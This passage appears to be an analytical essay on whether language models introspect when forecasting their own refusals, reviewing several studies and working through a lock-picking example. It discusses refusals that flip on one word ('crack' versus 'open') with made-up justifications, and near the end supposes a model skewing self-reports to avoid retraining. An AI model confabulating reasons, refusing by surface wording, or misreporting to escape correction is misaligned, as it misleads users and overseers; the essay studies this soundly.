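Self-simulation is the explanation closest to the everyday idea of looking inward. Binder and colleagues illustrate it with the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount". A model asked for the second letter of its next word might arrive at "Fuji" in one layer and extract the "u" a few layers later. Similarly, a model asked whether it would refuse the lock request would process the request inside the question much as if a user had sent it. It would reach the internal state that normally starts a refusal, and later layers would turn that state into the answer "yes, I would refuse".

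This would explain why models failed to predict their longer replies. It also suggests some reversals should be hard to predict. To predict what it would do without the locksmith's badge, the model has to simulate its response to a request that doesn't mention the badge while reading one that does.

A model could predict its own refusals without simulating how it would respond. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, discusses an earlier case study in which the mechanism a model used to tell whether it knew about a person or thing seemed to operate separately from the one that retrieved the facts. A model might similarly have one mechanism that refuses requests and another that estimates how likely a request is to be refused. The two would usually agree, but a trick that bypassed the first might not affect the second, and the model would then wrongly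 predict a refusal.

Experiments that alter a model's internal states could distinguish these possibilities. If the model predicts its response by simulating it, changing the states that lead to a refusal should also change the prediction. Guo and colleagues found this kind of link for predictions of exam answers with the hint still present, but much less evidence of it for predictions of answers without the hint.

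### What counts as introspection

Even if researchers knew that a model predicted its response by simulating it, they would still disagree about whether to call this introspection, because their definitions of the word range from very permissive to very strict.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a light definition. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. They require no more than this, partly because some philosophers think people understand themselves in much the same way as they understand others.

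Comșa and Shanahan apply their definition of introspection to two cases. In the first, Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then said that its creative process had included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini could not have done this, and the researchers conclude that it was imitating what human writers say. In the second, an older Gemini model wrote a sentence about elephants and judged whether its temperature setting was high or low. At a low temperature it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "low". At a high temperature it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents", and answered "high". Both answers were correct, and the temperature influenced them through the sentence, so the researchers count this as a minimal case of introspection, though they don't claim that the model is always right.

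Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a self-report can be accurate and caused by the state it describes without being introspective. Suppose someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake. You can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused your report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

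They also repeated the temperature test with four newer models from OpenAI and Google. They asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. Whatever the real setting was, the models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a crazy sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence.

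In a second experiment, the models judged the temperature used to generate their own sentences and those of other models. They were no more accurate about their own, but they did no better than chance on any of the sentences, so there was no success for privileged access to explain. The first experiment is more informative. It shows that a model's report can depend on an internal setting in some cases even though the model is easily misled.

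Binder and colleagues take a position between these two. By their definition, a model knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the same question and the first model's training data, does not. In their experiments, they gave the stronger model examples of the first model's behaviour instead of its training data.

Lindsey accepts that models can predict themselves better than they can predict other models, and attributes this to a model's privileged access to its own learned abstractions. But he prefers to call the ability self-modelling, because it doesn't show that the model has any explicit awareness of its own processing. To count as introspection, a model's description of its state must be accurate and must change if the state changes. The state must also influence the description internally, so a model that works out its state by reading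 its own earlier output doesn't qualify. The model must also represent the state as its own. A person who blurts out "love" when asked what they are thinking about may not meet this last condition, because they may not have noticed the thought until they said the word.

Lindsey tested whether models are aware of their internal states by adding the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activity and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Singh and colleagues argue that a model could pass this test by noticing only that something was unusual. They added a condition in which they left the model's activity alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in this condition too. Even when the models could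 also choose "the prompt was manipulated", they failed to distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injected thought. A model's predictions about its own refusals could have the same weakness if it predicts a reversal whenever the edited words look striking.

The definitions lead to different verdicts on the correct forecast about the apprentice locksmith:

| Standard | When the forecast would count as introspection |
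|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | if the process that decides whether to refuse helped produce the forecast |
| Binder and colleagues | if an equally informed outside model could not make it |
| Song, Lederman and colleagues | if no equally cheap method open to a third party is as reliable |
| Lindsey | if the model also registered its own tendency to help before it answered |

Self-simulation would meet the first standard and probably the second. Singh and colleagues say that it gives a model privileged access but uses only ordinary computation, so it would not meet Lindsey's standard. They compare it to judging whether a film review is positive, which also uses a network's internal states but is not introspection.

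Forecasts of refusals can hardly ever meet the standard in the third row, because a third party can send the request. To make a forecast, the model has to read the request and a question about it, then write a word or two. Testing whether it actually refuses requires it to read the request and write the first sentence of a reply. This takes a similar amount of computation and gives better evidence. The standard's authors designed it for internal states such as temperature, and they might not count a future response as one.

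Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, tried to rule out outside inference altogether. Four models had to repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns while raising a score that the researchers calculated from the models' internal activity. The text never changed and the prompt didn't explain the score, so an observer could not tell what it measured. The models showed no reliable control over the score. This task is harder than reporting an internal state, so their failure doesn't show that they lack access to such states.

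For a user who wants to know why a model refused, the causal link in the lightest definition matters most, because the user needs the stated reason to be the one that affected the response. The apprentice doesn't care whether someone else could also have discovered it.

### From a correct forecast to the reason for refusing

A correct forecast shows that a model can tell that a change matters, but not that it has given the right reason why. Suppose a user asks how to "crack" a pin-tumbler lock without its key. The model refuses and says that it objects to the harm this could do to the lock's owner. Asked whether it would still refuse if "crack" became "open", it predicts that it would help. The experimenter sends each version 20 times in fresh contexts, and the model refuses the "crack" version 19 times and the "open" version twice. Its prediction was right, even though both versions ask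 for the same instructions, which could do the owner the same harm.

This accurate forecast counts against the model's stated reason. The instructions and the danger to the owner would be the same with either word. If that danger had determined the response, the model would have refused both requests or answered both.

The reversal is the main evidence against the model's explanation, and would be even if the model had never made a forecast. The forecast also shows that the model had some information about the word's importance but left it out of the explanation. That doesn't make the explanation a lie, because one process may produce forecasts and another explanations, and information available to the first may not reach the second.

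The model's reason also has a possible defence. People who write "crack" may be more likely to be burglars, so the word could matter because it changes the estimated danger to the owner. Two more variants would test this:

| Variant | If the word itself decides | If the word matters as a sign of a burglar |
|---|---|---|
| "crack" a transparent training lock | refuses | helps |
| "open" a neighbour's lock while he is away | helps | refuses |

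If the model refuses both, the word and the danger probably each have some effect. If the results match the last column, concern for the owner played a part, but the explanation should also have mentioned that the user's wording suggested a bad purpose, so that an honest user would know what to change.

Some forecasts test a reason much better than others. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that the model refused because of the danger to the owner or because of the alarming word. The probabilities below are invented:

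| Observed reversal | Probability if danger decides | Probability if the word decides | Belief in "danger" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| helps when "crack" becomes "open" | 10% | 80% | 11% |
| helps when the lock is a training lock | 90% | 60% | 60% |

The last column is calculated with Bayes' rule, which gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) for the first row. The second reversal is consistent with the model's stated reason, but it only raises our belief in that reason from 50% to 60%, because "training lock" also makes the request sound more innocent. A model could correctly predict many such reversals without those predictions giving much support to its explanation. The most informative variants are those for which rival reasons would lead to different responses.

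Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model normally called it an accident. If Lindsey had added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the reply, it often said that it had meant the word and explained why the word had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the reply didn't have this effect. The model therefore seems to have checked its earlier activity to judge whether it had intended the word, but its explanation of why the word came to mind was made up.

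The same could happen with refusals. A model might correctly detect that it is inclined to refuse, then give the sort of reason people usually give for refusing. Its training text contains many such reasons, just as it contains many accounts of how writers revise their poems.

There is also evidence that models can report real influences on their decisions. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between products such as flats and refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each of whom gave random weights to five attributes. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When asked how much each attribute mattered, the models gave answers that correlated with the weights they were actually using (0.54 and 0.50). Models without this training could not guess the weights. Training the models to report accurately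 on some of the choices raised the correlations on others to about 0.75.

These reports were better than guesses but far from exact, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored a fact about their preferences during training instead of monitoring each decision as they made it. That distinction may not matter much to a user, because a model that had learned the true effect of the word "crack" on its refusals could correctly explain them either way.

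Researchers could usefully adapt this experiment to refusals by training a model to refuse harmless requests according to random weights on features such as the user's role, the stated purpose and the tone. They would then know the real reasons for the refusals and could compare them with the model's explanations and forecasts. This would show how often the model forecasts a reversal correctly but gives the wrong reason for it.

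### When a forecast is wrong

If the model predicts that it would refuse to help "open" a lock and then helps, the wrong prediction alone doesn't show that its concern for the owner was insincere. A locksmith might firmly believe that he would never open a door without proof of ownership, and then do so for a crying tenant at midnight. He was wrong about what he would do, but his objection may still have been sincere.

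A forecast sometimes fails only because the model refuses the same request on some tries and answers it on others. In other cases, the model may be overconfident or biased towards one answer. A habit of predicting refusal too often, like Claude Sonnet 4's in Gondil's experiment, is little evidence about whether any particular objection is genuine. Researchers can detect such a habit from a large set of forecasts, but not from a single wrong one.

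The model may also misreport something it could have reported correctly. When Comșa and Shanahan first asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one, but after they told it that it did, it sometimes gave a sensible estimate. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better. In both cases, a first answer would have understated the model's ability. Similarly, if developers have trained a model to sound cautious when asked about safety, that training might lead it to predict that it would refuse. Asking for the forecast in several ways would help to show whether the wording of the question caused the error.

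Deliberate concealment is also possible. Lindsey warns that a model with real introspective awareness could learn to misrepresent its internal states. The evidence for this would be stronger if a model forecast its refusals accurately in ordinary tests but made errors in its own favour when the prompt said that developers would use the answers to decide whether to retrain it. Even then, the errors would show that the model was misreporting its behaviour, but not which of its objections, if any, it had made up.

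### When to rely on a forecast

A forecast can be useful without any privileged access. In the "Are you sure?" test, GPT-4o predicted Llama's changes of answer about as well as Llama did, and both did much better than guessing. A user deciding whether to mention an apprenticeship needs an accurate forecast, whether or not another model could have made it. If another model is cheaper and equally accurate, they can ask that one.

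Binder and colleagues point out that their forecasting tasks have no practical use, because anyone who wants to know how a model would respond can run it. This is also true of most questions about refusals. If the apprentice wants to know whether the badge will help, sending the request with the badge takes no longer than asking about it.

Forecasts become more useful when there are many variants to check. Suppose a developer has 1,000 variants, 50 of which would reverse a refusal. A forecaster that correctly flags 80% of the reversals and wrongly flags 10% of the other variants will flag 135 in total, of which 40 are reversals. Testing each flagged variant 20 times takes 2,700 responses, compared with 20,000 for testing all 1,000. The developer would miss 10 reversals, which may be acceptable in a search for examples but not in a safety check.

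Running the variant can also be dangerous or impossible. A model that complied might delete files or send emails from a computer it controls, or produce usable instructions for a weapon. Developers can often run such tests in an isolated environment, where the model's actions have no outside effect, and the results are better evidence than a forecast. When no such environment exists, or when the situation involves people and events that nobody can reproduce, a forecast may be the only evidence available. In those cases, it helps to know how accurate the model's forecasts were on similar requests that could be tested.

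A model's prediction of its own behaviour can be a better guide to what it usually does than a single run. If a model refuses a variant 70% of the time, one response has a 70% chance of showing its usual behaviour. The chance rises to 84% for the majority of five responses and 92% for the majority of 11. A well-calibrated forecast of "70%" would be more informative than one response, but repeated runs soon become more informative than the forecast, and they don't depend on the model's knowledge of itself.
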